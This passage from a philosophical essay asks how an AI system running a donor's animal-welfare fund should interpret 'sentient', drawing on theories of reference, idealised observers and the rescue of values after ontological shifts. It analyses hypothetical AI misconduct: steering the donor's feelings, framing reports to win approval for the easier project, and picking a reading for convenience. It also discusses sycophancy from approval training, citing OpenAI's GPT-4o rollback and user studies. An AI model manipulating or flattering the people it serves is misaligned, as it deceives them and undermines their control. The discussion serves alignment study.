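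The reading also leaves the final judgment to the donor, whereas the description reading required the system to weigh her beliefs against one another, and the example reading required it to decide which resemblance to her dog mattered. It is also practical, because social scientists already know how to measure preferences. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, acknowledge this but point out that being easy to implement doesn't make a target correct, and that some people's preferences are sadistic. They see little wrong with a personal assistant that follows its owner's preferences if it can significantly affect only her, but they don't think one person's preferences should govern a system that can shape the future of humanity. The fund falls between these cases, because the money is the donor's but how it is spent affects the animals.

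### Fixing the standard to the donor as she is

A system that follows the donor's reactions can ensure that every animal she cares about gets help either by helping more animals or by getting her to care about fewer. After months of messages describing crabs as small machines, she may stop reacting to crabs. On a simple version of the reading, crabs would then have stopped being sentient.

Vallentyne discusses the general form of this problem, which he calls the problem of depraved reactions. If an act is wrong whenever the people around at the time would disapprove of it, then a change in the atmosphere that made everyone enjoy torture would make torture permissible. His solution is to make the standard rigid, which means fixing it to the dispositions of particular people at a particular time. For the fund, the difference is this:

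- *Moving standard:* an animal counts at time *t* if the donor, as she is at *t*, would respond to it with concern under conditions *C*.
- *Fixed standard:* an animal counts at time *t* if the donor, as she was when she gave the instruction, would respond to it with concern under conditions *C*.

If she gave the instruction in January and the messages changed her by May, the fixed standard still depends on the donor as she was in January. Influencing her feelings would no longer change which animals count, so a system that really had this goal would have no reason to do it. *C* can include facts she didn't know in January, so the standard still allows for learning. But it excludes changes of character that she might welcome, such as growing fonder of crabs after a summer of working with them, without learning anything new.

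Smith objects that fixing the standard doesn't make it any less arbitrary. Someone who cares about justice may condemn the person he would have been if he had cared only about himself, but that person would condemn him in return. Lewis denied that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed, but admitted that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying it. This is a serious worry about a theory of morality, but it matters less for the fund, which only has to show that the donor was acting on her January dispositions when she gave the money, not that those dispositions were correct.

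Vallentyne argues that a rigid account is not really response-dependent, because the reactions only pick out whatever feature of the thing causes them. In the same way, we can pick out water as the stuff that we drink and that flows in rivers, although it would still be H₂O if nobody drank it. The fund's system would therefore look for the feature of animals that caused, or would have caused, the donor's informed concern in January. This resembles the example reading, except that the feature needn't be a natural kind. Vallentyne allows it to be a disjunction, so it might be "has B, or has A and visibly limps". Biologists wouldn't recognise that as a kind, and the donor might be embarrassed to see it written down.

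### Who shows her the film

People's reactions depend on how things look and how someone presents them. The donor might have felt less if the film had had no music, or if the crab had been a spider. Vallentyne requires the response to be to the object itself and not to its surroundings, which would rule out the effect of the music. The system could check for such effects by varying the soundtrack, the order of the pages and the name of the animal, and relying only on the reactions that stay the same. Hens would still have an advantage because people find their distress easier to read. A good report might remove that advantage by explaining what a crab does when it is hurt.

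The problem is harder if the system also writes the report. If the hen project is easier to administer, the system can open with the diagram, put B on the first page and leave the broken leg to an appendix, without writing anything false. The donor would then approve the hens, and the system would record that it had done what she wanted.

The fixed standard is a partial reply. Under it, a reaction that the system has steered is poor evidence of how she would respond under *C*, so a system with the right goal should have a reason to avoid steering her. But this works only if *C* specifies what a fair presentation is, and no presentation is completely neutral, since either A or B has to come first. Letting someone else write the report would help, as would having one advocate for the hens and another for the crabs. None of this helps if developers trained the system on the approval it actually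 received, because it would then have learned to get approval, whatever standard the developers had in mind.

### The idealised donor

Some of these problems seem to disappear if the system follows an idealised self who couldn't be misled by a soundtrack. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were. Roderick Firth gave a philosophical version in 1952. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* explains, Firth's ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines everything vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise normal.

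*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* argues that philosophers who explain value by our responses rarely count all our actual responses, so they owe a reason for privileging some of them. We trust a rested referee over a tired one because she is more often right about where the ball landed. On the reaction reading, though, there is no independent fact about crabs for the better reaction to be right about. Firth's method suggests an answer. He based his list on the reasons people actually dismiss one another's moral verdicts, such as ignorance or bias. The donor likewise has her own habits of taking back reactions, and the system can use those habits to idealise her.

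This works for the mechanical crab, but her habits fall far short of determining a single ideal self. She may come to see B as a minor refinement if she reads about A first, or A as a reflex if she reads about B first, even though she ends up knowing the same facts either way. She could choose how the idealisation should go, but she may be undecided about that too, and leaving the choice to her idealised self assumes that we already know which self that is. Reflecting for longer, or with greater mental capacity, could change the result again, and nothing determines when to stop.

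One reply is that different orders of reading may lead her to the same reaction. If nearly all of them leave her wanting to spare the crabs, it hardly matters that none is privileged, and the system could act on the majority. That is a reasonable hope for many questions, but a weaker one for crabs, since the two orders of reading lead to different answers on exactly the question the facts left open.

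Idealisation also gives up some of what made the reading attractive, because the donor no longer has the last word. An idealised version of her does, and since that person doesn't exist, the system has to estimate what she would say. The encyclopedia calls a related difficulty the Missing Motivation Problem. A belief about how an ideal observer would respond may not motivate an actual person. Richard Joyce compares it to the belief that drunken Vikings would mock what you are doing. If the system told the donor that a perfectly informed version of her would prefer crabs, she could reasonably ask why she should care.

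She also might not accept that concern, even ideal concern, is what makes an animal count. She might say that an injured crab *deserves* concern, and would deserve it even if nobody felt any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* draws the same distinction for being lovable, which depends on whether it is fitting to love someone, not merely on whether people do or could love them. If she is right, her reactions are evidence of what matters, not the standard for it, and the system still needs to know whether A or B makes concern fitting.

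### Where the reaction came from

Suppose biologists showed that people feel for animals with soft faces and large eyes because such feelings led their ancestors to look after babies. The donor might then wonder whether to trust her indifference to crabs. Arguments that raise this kind of doubt are called evolutionary debunking arguments. Dale and Saad explain them with a thought experiment, based on one by Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Similarly, if natural selection shaped our values without tracking what is right, we may have no reason to trust them.

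On the reaction reading, there is no independent truth for the donor's reactions to miss, but where those reactions came from may still matter. Dale and Saad argue that evidence about a moral belief's origins can count against it even if morality depends on our attitudes. Imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would give up that belief after reflecting on all the facts, including how the belief evolved. If her reflective attitudes set the standard, evidence about the belief's evolution is evidence against it. People may also want an AI system to take such evidence into account.

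On this reading, the origin of a reaction can discredit it only if the donor would discount the reaction on learning where it came from. The system could include the biology in the report and see what concern remains. It shouldn't discount the reaction for her, because the argument is hard to limit to one reaction. Her concern for hens presumably has an evolutionary history too. Dale and Saad give the example of an AI system that learns to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribalism, then rejects the special importance of friends and family for the same reason.

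### Training on approval

Developers have already tried the simplest version, which follows the user's immediate reaction, on a large scale. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the rollout on 25 April and began a full rollback three days later.

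Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI believes that the ratings and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would shift the target from the user's immediate reaction towards the reaction they would have later, knowing more.

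The problem extends beyond one update. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts an earlier finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that another model rated conversations with GPT‑4o and the later GPT‑5.2 as showing both agreement and flattery, on average, across 30 tasks.

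*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test, described in an earlier version of the paper from 2025, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

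They then randomly assigned people to sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers. In one experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict and an AI model's response to it. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight rounds. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic answers compared with the non-sycophantic ones.

| What participants rated | Invented conflict | Their own conflict |
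|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the response | 9% higher | 9% higher |

The smaller effects in the second experiment are more realistic, and they are still a problem for a system that learns from approval. The flattering answers changed how people saw their own conduct and also got better ratings, so a developer who trained on those ratings would reward the change. The sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, and in the grant case the crabs are in that person's position.

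What people approve of also depends on which reaction researchers record. Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and explained their thinking at greater length. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one. Lee also describes a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to merely agree reduced the number of answers that went along with a user's delusions by 73.8%. Developers can therefore make a model less sycophantic fairly easily, but they may well undo the change if they judge it by which version users like better.

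## Whether a theory of reference can settle the choice

The fund's system now has three readings of "sentient", and they can send the money to different animals. It would be convenient if philosophers of language could say which reading is right, since they have argued for decades about what gives a word its reference. The argument for leaving the choice to them is short:

1. The system should pursue whatever the donors' word "sentient" refers to.
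2. One theory of reference is correct for words like "sentient".
3. So the system should use the reading that matches that theory.

Even if both premises are true, the argument doesn't award the grant. If the causal-historical theory is correct, the system should follow the donors' examples, but every dog and cow from which they learned the word has both A and B. The argument could still narrow the field. (It would probably leave out the reaction reading, because the theories that compete in this debate are the description theory, the causal-historical theory and combinations of the two.)

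### Experiments on words for kinds

Whether one theory is correct depends partly on how people use words, which researchers have been testing for about thirty years. In *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, Genone and Lombrozo (2012) invented a disease called "tyleritis" and described two speakers who used the word. They varied whether the speakers associated the same description with the word and whether their uses of it had the same causal origin. Participants then said whether the two speakers were thinking about the same disease.

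Hansen (2015) reports in *Experimental philosophy of language* that 98% of participants said yes when both description and origin matched, 2% when neither matched, 44% when only the origin matched, and 53% when only the description matched. Genone and Lombrozo concluded that most people use both kinds of information. If about half of the participants had followed only descriptions and the other half only origins, the people who said yes in one of the mixed cases should have said no in the other, but Genone and Lombrozo found no such correlation. Their conclusion supports a hybrid theory, on which a word has one meaning but description and causal history both help determine what it refers to.

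Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, argue instead that a word like "tiger" can take either a descriptive or a causal-historical reading, depending on the conversation. Their experiments used the catoblepas, a legendary beast with scales on its back and a deadly gaze. They told participants that researchers think the legend grew out of encounters with wildebeests. On a description theory, catoblepas never existed, because nothing fits the description, whereas on a causal-historical theory they are wildebeests that people described badly.

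In one experiment, participants said whether catoblepas were more like rabbits, which exist, or like goblins, which don't. After reading an ordinary passage about triceratops, they tended to choose goblins. They favored goblins significantly less after reading that earlier scientists had held many false beliefs about triceratops, including that it was a bison. In another experiment, participants tended to agree that catoblepas are wildebeests but to disagree that wildebeests are catoblepas. They also accepted "Catoblepas are wildebeests" more readily than "Catoblepas exist", even when the two sentences appeared side by side. Nichols and colleagues explain these results by saying that people switch between two readings of the same word.

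Hansen notes simpler explanations for some of these answers. Someone who thinks catoblepas are one variety of wildebeest will agree that catoblepas are wildebeests but deny that wildebeests are catoblepas. Someone who agrees that "catoblepas" refers to wildebeests may mean only that the legend came from them. The effect of the triceratops passage is harder to explain away and is the study's best evidence that context matters.

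Michael Devitt had long defended the causal-historical theory and hoped that a better test would vindicate it. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, Devitt and Porter (2021) objected that asking people to judge a ready-made sentence gives them wording they might not have chosen themselves. They rewrote the catoblepas story to make the link with wildebeests clearer and asked 80 people to write what textbooks on the history of science should say about the animal. They discarded 27 answers as unclear. They then ran the sentence-judging tests with new participants.

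| What participants did | Participants counted | Answers treating catoblepas as real |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote what textbooks should say | 53 | 57% |
| Judged whether catoblepas were real animals, falsely described | 38 | 89% |
| Judged whether catoblepas did not really exist | 40 | 17.5% |
| Saw both statements together and chose either or both | 40 | 60% |

People mostly agreed with whichever statement they saw. When another 62 people judged both statements in turn, half contradicted themselves, nearly always by accepting both. One person in the writing test contradicted themselves within a single sentence, writing that the animals were actually wildebeests "so there is no such thing as Catoblepas".

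If "catoblepas" were ambiguous for these people, they should have noticed that the question could go either way. But Devitt and Porter's participants rated their confidence at more than 8 out of 10 on average, and those who contradicted themselves showed no sign of having two meanings in mind when they explained their answers. Devitt and Porter suspect that the test itself was faulty. Participants had met the word a minute earlier, so it had no settled meaning in their language, and they had to guess what the experimenter meant by it. "Tyleritis" has the same problem. People have also contradicted themselves about a familiar word, though in a bizarre story. In 1996 Nick Braisby and colleagues told people that cats had turned out to be robots controlled from Mars, and in one of their experiments 31% gave the same verdict on a statement that Tibby is a cat and a statement that she isn't.

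Later evidence is divided. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports an online experiment in which 600 people read about newly discovered samples that looked exactly like a familiar kind but differed in deep structure, such as a water-like liquid that isn't H₂O. Across three types of question, the answers didn't show the ambiguity that Nichols and colleagues would predict, and were consistent with the view that only a sample's underlying nature determines whether it belongs to the kind. But Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that people use two sets of criteria. In the experiment that Devitt and Porter find most persuasive, scientists had produced a fish by modifying the genes of salmon, and participants were less willing to call it salmon in a scientific context than in a legal one. The word was familiar and the story was realistic, unlike stories about a liquid that matches water in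 everything but its chemistry.

Appearance seems to matter in the other direction too. Jussi Haukioja and colleagues (2020) described a planet where H₂O forms greenish lumps that stay solid up to about 800°C, and concluded that a sample needs some of water's familiar observable properties, as well as the right structure, to count as water. Devitt and Porter reply that a substance that behaves so differently probably has a different deep nature, even if its formula is H₂O. They suggest repeating the experiment with animals whose odd appearance has an ordinary environmental cause. Crabs would suit such a test, because in the grant case they have the same mechanism A as dogs, but their bodies show injury very differently.

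How people use kind words also varies with what they know. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian chemists with laypeople. In one experiment, 62 chemists and 48 laypeople were equally ready to accept that various liquids people call water are types of water, but the chemists were readier to accept that the same liquids are "only partly water". Laypeople found the liquids most central to human life and most often encountered to be the most typical kinds of water. The estimated proportion of H₂O played little part in their judgments and a modest part in the chemists'. If the use of "sentient" varies similarly, the scientists who discover A and B could come to use the word differently from the donors without anyone making a mistake.

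None of these experiments tested a word for something people value, but a method for doing so exists. *Empirical investigation of indexical externalism about "social-kind" terms* sets out to test whether people change their statements after learning more about what a word refers to, and it includes words for social phenomena whose meaning most theorists consider conventional or contested. The fund's system could try this on a donor who has said that a silent, injured rabbit isn't sentient. If she takes the statement back when she learns that the rabbit has the same mechanisms as her dog, that suggests she follows examples. If she insists that the statement was true as she meant it, that suggests she follows a description.

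### One theory for every word

Devitt and Porter conclude that researchers have been asking the wrong question, because different theories are probably true of different words. Biologists use "echidna" for whatever shares a certain hidden nature or ancestry, so the causal-historical theory fits it. "Predator" applies to anything that preys on other animals, so a description theory may be enough. Words like "salmon" and "water" are used in both science and cooking, and Devitt and Porter think a hybrid theory suits most of them.

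"Sentient" might be a hybrid too. Donors want to know what is happening inside an animal, and would feel cheated by a convincing toy. They also have firm beliefs about what sentience does, and might refuse to apply the word to a mechanism that did none of it. On Devitt and Porter's account, the two factors in a hybrid word, description and history, normally pick out the same things, and when they don't, there is no fact about whether the word applies. So if a system discovered that the hybrid theory is true of "sentient", it would have a correct theory of reference that could not settle those cases.

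Using a condition common to many theories, instead of choosing between them, doesn't decide the grant either. According to *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, a concept can refer to a natural kind on quite a variety of theories if the kind explains why people's inferences with the concept succeed. This condition is close to Shea's proposal about successful predictions, and it leaves the same problem, because A explains some of the donors' successful inferences from dogs to hens and B explains others.

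### Arguments from reference

Philosophers often use a theory of reference to reach conclusions about what exists. *Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) describes how they do this. They adopt a theory of reference, use it to show that a word refers or fails to refer, and then conclude that the thing exists or doesn't. For example, some philosophers of mind hold that everyday psychology is so badly wrong that nothing fits its description of beliefs, and conclude that there are no beliefs. William Lycan was prepared to grant that much of everyday psychology is wrong, but because he favoured a causal-historical theory of reference, he concluded only that people have been mistaken about beliefs. The dispute over whether races exist has followed a similar course.

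Someone would follow the same three steps to argue that crabs are not sentient because nothing in a crab fits the donors' idea of sentience. Mallon and colleagues doubt such arguments because philosophers support their theories of reference with intuitions about cases, and people's intuitions differ.

Their main evidence concerns a case of Kripke's about names. Suppose all John has heard about Gödel is that Gödel proved a famous theorem, but in fact a man called Schmidt proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. In 2004 Machery, Mallon and two colleagues asked students in the United States and Hong Kong whether John is talking about the thief or the prover when he says "Gödel". According to Hansen, 58% of the Western participants chose the thief, as Kripke would, but only 29% of the East Asian participants did. There was also plenty of disagreement within each group.

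Mallon and colleagues consider three ways to accommodate this variation:

- *Give up theories of reference.* Then there is nothing to argue from.
- *Choose a theory for its consequences.* A philosopher who wants to say that science progresses could adopt the theory that supports saying so, but then the theory of reference is no longer doing the arguing. A system that adopted the example reading because it liked the result for crabs would be in the same position.
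- *Let the correct theory vary with the speaker's intuitions.* One person could then truly say "Beliefs exist" while another truly said "Beliefs do not exist", much as people on the telephone in New York and Paris can truly give different times.

They reject the last option because nobody knows other people's intuitions across the enormous range of relevant cases, or even their own. If reference depended on those intuitions, we could never tell whether two people who seemed to disagree really did.

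Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson (2010), in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, reply that the evidence is weaker than it looks and matters less than Mallon and colleagues suppose. Asking whom John is talking about may amount to asking whom he has in mind, and that need not be the person his word refers to. A better test would be whether John takes back what he said once he learns about Schmidt. Kripke also relies little on the Gödel case in his book. His main argument is that most people who use the name "Feynman" can say only that he was a famous physicist, which doesn't single anyone out, yet they still refer to Feynman. The 2004 experiment didn't test that argument.

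They also deny that differences in how words get their reference would ruin communication. Suppose that in some parts of Melbourne "Gödel" refers to Gödel through a chain of speakers, and in other parts through the description "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Kevin sees a plaque reading "Gödel lived here" and doesn't know which part he is in, but he still understands it. And if ignorance of other people's intuitions did make communication impossible, so would ignorance of the descriptions they associate with names. Description theories would then be false, and philosophers could still use their falsity as a premise.

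These replies work well for philosophers, who can say that the causal-historical theory is true of their own way of speaking. They help the fund's system much less. Kevin doesn't need to know how "Gödel" gets its reference, because the name refers to the same man on either theory. The system has a problem because the donors' descriptions and examples may pick out different animals. It also has to follow the donors' way of speaking, even if philosophers speak differently, and two donors may differ. The experiments with catoblepas and salmon are also relevant because they concern words for kinds, which Mallon and colleagues had said needed further study.

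So probably no single theory is correct for all such words. One may still be correct for "sentient" as a given donor uses it, and careful questioning might reveal which. The argument would then depend on whether the system should pursue whatever the word refers to under that theory.

### Moral Twin Earth

Richard Boyd suggested in 1988 that moral words work much like words for natural kinds. On this view, "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word, so that over time they tend to apply it to things with that property. Moral knowledge could then grow the way chemical knowledge has. Boyd argued by analogy with science that people could know a good deal about a moral property without observing it directly. As Ichikawa and colleagues point out, he did not simply assume that the causal-historical theory is true of every word.

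In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested the proposal with a new version of Putnam's thought experiment. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to weigh up actions, decide what to do and criticise one another. Suppose that a property to do with good consequences regulates the use of "right" on Earth, while a property to do with duties regulates it on Moral Twin Earth. The uses differ in this way because people there feel guilt a little more readily than we do and sympathy a little less.

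Once Oscar and his double learn that one of them has been using "water" for H₂O and the other for XYZ, they have nothing left to argue about. But a visitor from Moral Twin Earth who calls it wrong to break a promise in order to save several lives seems to disagree with an Earth person who calls it right, and they would go on disagreeing after someone explained what regulated each of their words. If "right" worked like "water", they would not be contradicting each other. Horgan and Timmons concluded that the meaning of a moral word doesn't depend on the property that regulates its use.

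Suppose that A regulates our donors' use of "deserves help", and that B regulates its use among donors to a similar fund on Moral Twin Earth. The two groups meet on a beach covered in injured crabs. Our donors say that the crabs deserve help, and the other donors say that they don't. A linguist could truthfully report that each group has applied its own phrase correctly, but the two groups would still have to decide whether to spend money on the crabs.

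"Sentient" is not a moral word in quite this sense. If one group had used it for A and another for B, they might readily agree that they had been discussing different capacities. But our donors could still say, "If 'sentient' has meant B all along, we chose the wrong word, because we want the crabs spared too." A system that pursued only what the word referred to would spend the money on the hens despite the donors' objections.

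A system should usually carry out the donors' instructions rather than work out what they ought to have wanted, because this stops it from replacing their aims with its own. But people follow the wording of an instruction because it is usually good evidence of what the person wanted. Here a discovery has exposed a possible gap between the wording and what the donors wanted, which nobody could have foreseen when writing the instruction.

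Moral realists, who believe there are moral facts to discover, have several answers to Horgan and Timmons. David Merli argued in 2002 that reference depends on what would regulate each community's words after its moral inquiry had gone as well as it could. The two communities might then converge. If so, they were talking about one property from the start, and their disagreement was genuine. This would preserve the link between reference and what to do. For the fund, it would mean that the two groups of donors would eventually agree about crabs. They may, but in the grant case they already know all about A and B, so agreement would have to come from further moral reflection, and the system would be relying on an outcome nobody has seen.

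Another answer is that people can disagree without referring to the same thing. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) discuss an argument over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides know all the relevant facts about the horse and may well mean different things by "athlete", but they still disagree about how to use the word, which matters because of the admiration that goes with it. A realist can say the same of Moral Twin Earth and keep the view that the two communities' words refer to different properties. This answer is plausible, but it doesn't solve the fund's problem, because the dispute about the crabs continues even after everyone has agreed about reference.

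Janice Dowell (2016) questions the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment. She argues that knowing how to use English words gives English speakers no special insight into the words of an imaginary community. Devitt and Porter's trouble with "catoblepas" somewhat supports her caution. If she is right, the thought experiment doesn't refute Boyd. But the donors' complaint that they chose the wrong word doesn't depend on an imaginary community, and it would make just as much sense if Boyd's theory were true.

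### Nichols on free will

If a theory of reference leaves the choice open, we have to make it on other grounds. Shaun Nichols, who worked on the catoblepas experiments, proposes this for free will in *Bound* (2015). Suppose people believe that a free choice is one that earlier events did not determine, but earlier events in fact determine every human choice. Some philosophers conclude that free will does not exist. Others conclude that it exists and that people were wrong about what it is like, as they once were about whales. Nichols thinks that each side relies on a legitimate way of fixing what "free will" refers to, so "Free will exists" can be true in one conversation and false in another.

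On what he calls the discretionary view, neither way of talking misuses the term "free will", so practical considerations can help decide between them. Someone who wants to end punishment for its own sake may have good reason to say that free will is an illusion, while someone who worries that this would weaken people's sense of responsibility may have reason to keep the term and correct the beliefs that go with it.

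The proposal doesn't need the ambiguity theory, which the 600-person experiment counts against. If a hybrid theory is true of "free will" and its two factors conflict, there is no fact about which verdict is correct, just as under the ambiguity theory, so practical reasons can decide without overriding any fact. The proposal would face a problem only if a single theory were true of the word and gave a definite answer. Even then, people could decide to change how they use the word.

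In the case of the fund, the discretionary view would allow "sentient" to include crabs if there were good enough practical reasons. The discretion would have to belong to the donors. If it belonged to the system, the system could choose B because the hen project involves less paperwork, and it would not be misusing the word.

The fund's case is harder than the free will case. People deciding how to talk about free will can appeal to other things they care about, such as fair punishment and keeping promises, and can state these without using the term. The donors used "sentient" to state the very thing they cared about. If the system's only record of their aims is the sentence "reduce the suffering of sentient animals", it can't work out which reading of "sentient" best serves those aims without already having chosen one. It needs other evidence, such as the donors' letters, their earlier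 grants or how they treat animals. If a donor has refused for years to let anyone boil a lobster alive in her kitchen, the system has some reason to help crabs, whatever "sentient" refers to.

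## Whether a value should outlast the thing it was about

A donor who won't let anyone boil a lobster in her kitchen is taking a view on whether lobsters deserve her concern. She may have no opinion about what "sentient" refers to. Even if the fund's system established beyond doubt that it refers to B, she could learn what B is and still ask why having it should earn an animal her help. If the word turned out to refer to nothing, hens would still break their legs, and it wouldn't follow that this had stopped mattering. Chemists didn't face this problem when they gave up phlogiston, because nobody had valued phlogiston.

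### Rescuing the utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a default for such cases in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the reference site Arbital. (A utility function scores possible states of the world by how much an agent values them.) He starts from the rule that a new scientific theory must still explain what people already observe. Astronomers who decided that the Earth goes round the Sun, for example, still had to explain why the Sun appears to rise each morning. Similarly, he holds that a new theory about what things are made of should by default leave our values as they were. If X turns out to be made of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X, unless some further consideration counts against it.

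Yudkowsky asks us to imagine that people value warmth for its own sake, and want the world outside them to be warm rather than just to feel warm. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and someone who pictures the particles gets no cosy feeling. Yudkowsky thinks she would be wrong to conclude that there is no real warmth, only particles that fool our nerves. The bathwater is still warm now that we know what its warmth consists of, just as a sock is still a sock although it consists of threads. The picture leaves her unmoved because human emotions attach to the way people naturally represent the world, and nobody is born representing heat as motion. He therefore thinks she should make a habit of imagining warmth whenever she pictures the particles.

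On this account, "There is no such thing as heat" contains a hidden value judgement. Physics shows only that heat is not one of the world's basic ingredients. The despairing person has added the assumption that only a basic ingredient could be worth having.

But nothing in logic forces her to take it back. The Arbital article compares three agents:

- *The confused agent* still has feelings about warmth, doesn't know what to do with them, and wants to resolve the tension.
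- *The indifferent agent* has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back.
- *The rescuing agent* feels about the motion of particles as people used to feel about warmth.

The confused agent could become either of the other two, and both are stable because neither would choose to change. Yudkowsky admits that wanting to be consistent therefore doesn't determine which one the confused agent should become. The indifferent agent will be no more persuaded by arguments for warmth than most people would be by arguments for paperclips. He appeals only to the confused agent's intuitions, particularly the thought that it isn't very sensible to end up valuing nothing in the world one actually lives in.

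Any argument about what to value has to start from something the listener already cares about, so it is hard to see what could replace this one, even if it seems thin. Yudkowsky adds that people are perhaps lucky that they can't edit their own minds. Someone who has talked herself into indifference still has the old feelings and may come to care again. If the fund's system could rewrite its own goal, and resolved its confusion by deleting its concern for animals, it would have no feelings left to restore that concern.

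### Chili peppers, caloric and divine command

Warmth is an easy case because the motion of particles corresponds closely to heat. *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that people usually illustrate the problem with examples where it is moderately obvious what humans would want.

Yudkowsky considers a case where something people value as one kind turns out to be two. Suppose people had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, and then learned that the two are physically quite different. By default, both kinds would inherit the value. But the discovery might change how people felt, and he leaves open which kinds should inherit the value in that case.

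The default passes value on to both halves of a split, but this doesn't show that it favours crabs. People had already valued the two kinds of heat separately, because a chili pepper has one and a fireplace has the other. The donors never met A without B, so a rule to value Y as they valued X gives them a reason to value A and B together but doesn't determine what either is worth alone.

The rule also needs a limit, because people can build a value on a mistake. Suppose someone who loved warmth came to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and decided that the fluid was what made warmth good. When she learns that caloric doesn't exist, the Arbital article recommends that she go back to the feeling she had before she heard of caloric and attach it to the motion of particles, rather than value the closest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity.

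A believer who defined goodness as whatever God wants and then stops believing in God faces the same choice. She could lament God's absence forever, find whatever most resembles God and obey that, or return to the moral feelings behind her theory and work out what they support in a world without God. All three positions are stable, and Yudkowsky again relies on which one a confused person would find most appealing, which he thinks is the third.

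A creature can rewind only if it has something earlier to go back to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born with the sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are right. If they began to doubt that she knew everything, they would have no earlier feeling to recover. They would have to stretch the value they had, by obeying queens who merely know a lot, or by trying to build one who knows as much as possible. (He remarks that they would more likely ask the queen what to do.)

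Other theories involve no factual mistake. Alice believes in private property, partly because her parents told her, correctly, that East Germany did worse economically than West Germany. Then she realises that property consists of atoms and that her body keeps exchanging atoms with the air. She could rebuild her theory from her feelings about ownership and reward, but she might just as reasonably keep the whole theory and say that people can own atoms.

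Yudkowsky doesn't decide how many such theories an AI system should keep when it works out what someone would want. It could keep every theory that doesn't need an enormous stretch, distrust those that people reached by fragile reasoning, or discard them all and use only the feelings. Alice probably wouldn't regard the last option as help. Discarding every theory could also lose conclusions that people value more than the premises. For example, the belief that God created all souls equal seems to have helped turn Christians against slavery. But Yudkowsky also thinks that the great majority of explicit moral theories are incoherent, evil or both. The best rule may be whichever one produces a result that people could live with, but nobody can yet compute the results. He suggests letting one person look at them, but then objects that an ancient Greek would have recoiled from a future that cared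 so little for a glorious death in battle.

### If experience is one physical property among many

Rescuing a value assumes that a thing can keep its importance once we know what it is made of. Some philosophers doubt that this is true of consciousness. In *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, Geoffrey Lee (2012) argues that if reductive materialism is true, and consciousness is therefore some complicated physical or functional property, it is unlikely to be uniquely important, because other very similar properties will be just as important.

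Lee imagines a community of "lobster exclusionists". Suppose lobsters only just count as conscious in our sense of the word. The exclusionists use a very similar word with a slightly narrower meaning that excludes lobsters. Both communities say that it is wrong to boil lobsters alive if they feel conscious pain, but only ours concludes that people should stop. Intuitively, the exclusionists have missed what matters. Lee expects most materialists to disagree on reflection, since two properties that differ so little can hardly differ greatly in importance. His more radical example is an alien whose brain does much the same job as ours by entirely different means. If consciousness is the human mechanism, the alien isn't conscious, but Lee thinks it may have something equally significant.

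The argument behind these examples is roughly as follows. If consciousness is a complex physical property, introspection doesn't show us its nature. A property's importance depends on its nature and perhaps its surroundings. So an observer with a complete physical description of us could judge the importance of consciousness better than we can, even if it had never been conscious. If that observer compared human brains with alien ones, it would probably find no single property that stood out.

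Lee calls this bottom-up judging. A top-down judge starts from the conviction that consciousness matters and infers that whatever physical property it turns out to be must matter too. Yudkowsky's rescue works this way.

John Hawthorne objected that the bottom-up method would undermine too much. Truth presumably has near-copies too, relations between sentences and the world with slightly different definitions. We care whether it is true that our hair is on fire, not whether the sentence has one of these other properties, though an observer who had only the definitions might not see why. Lee replies that nobody has explained how such insight from the inside is supposed to work. He has a point about whether consciousness marks a deep division in nature, the only kind of importance he argues about in detail. His reply is weaker for moral importance, because probably no description would show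 someone who cared about nothing that pain is bad.

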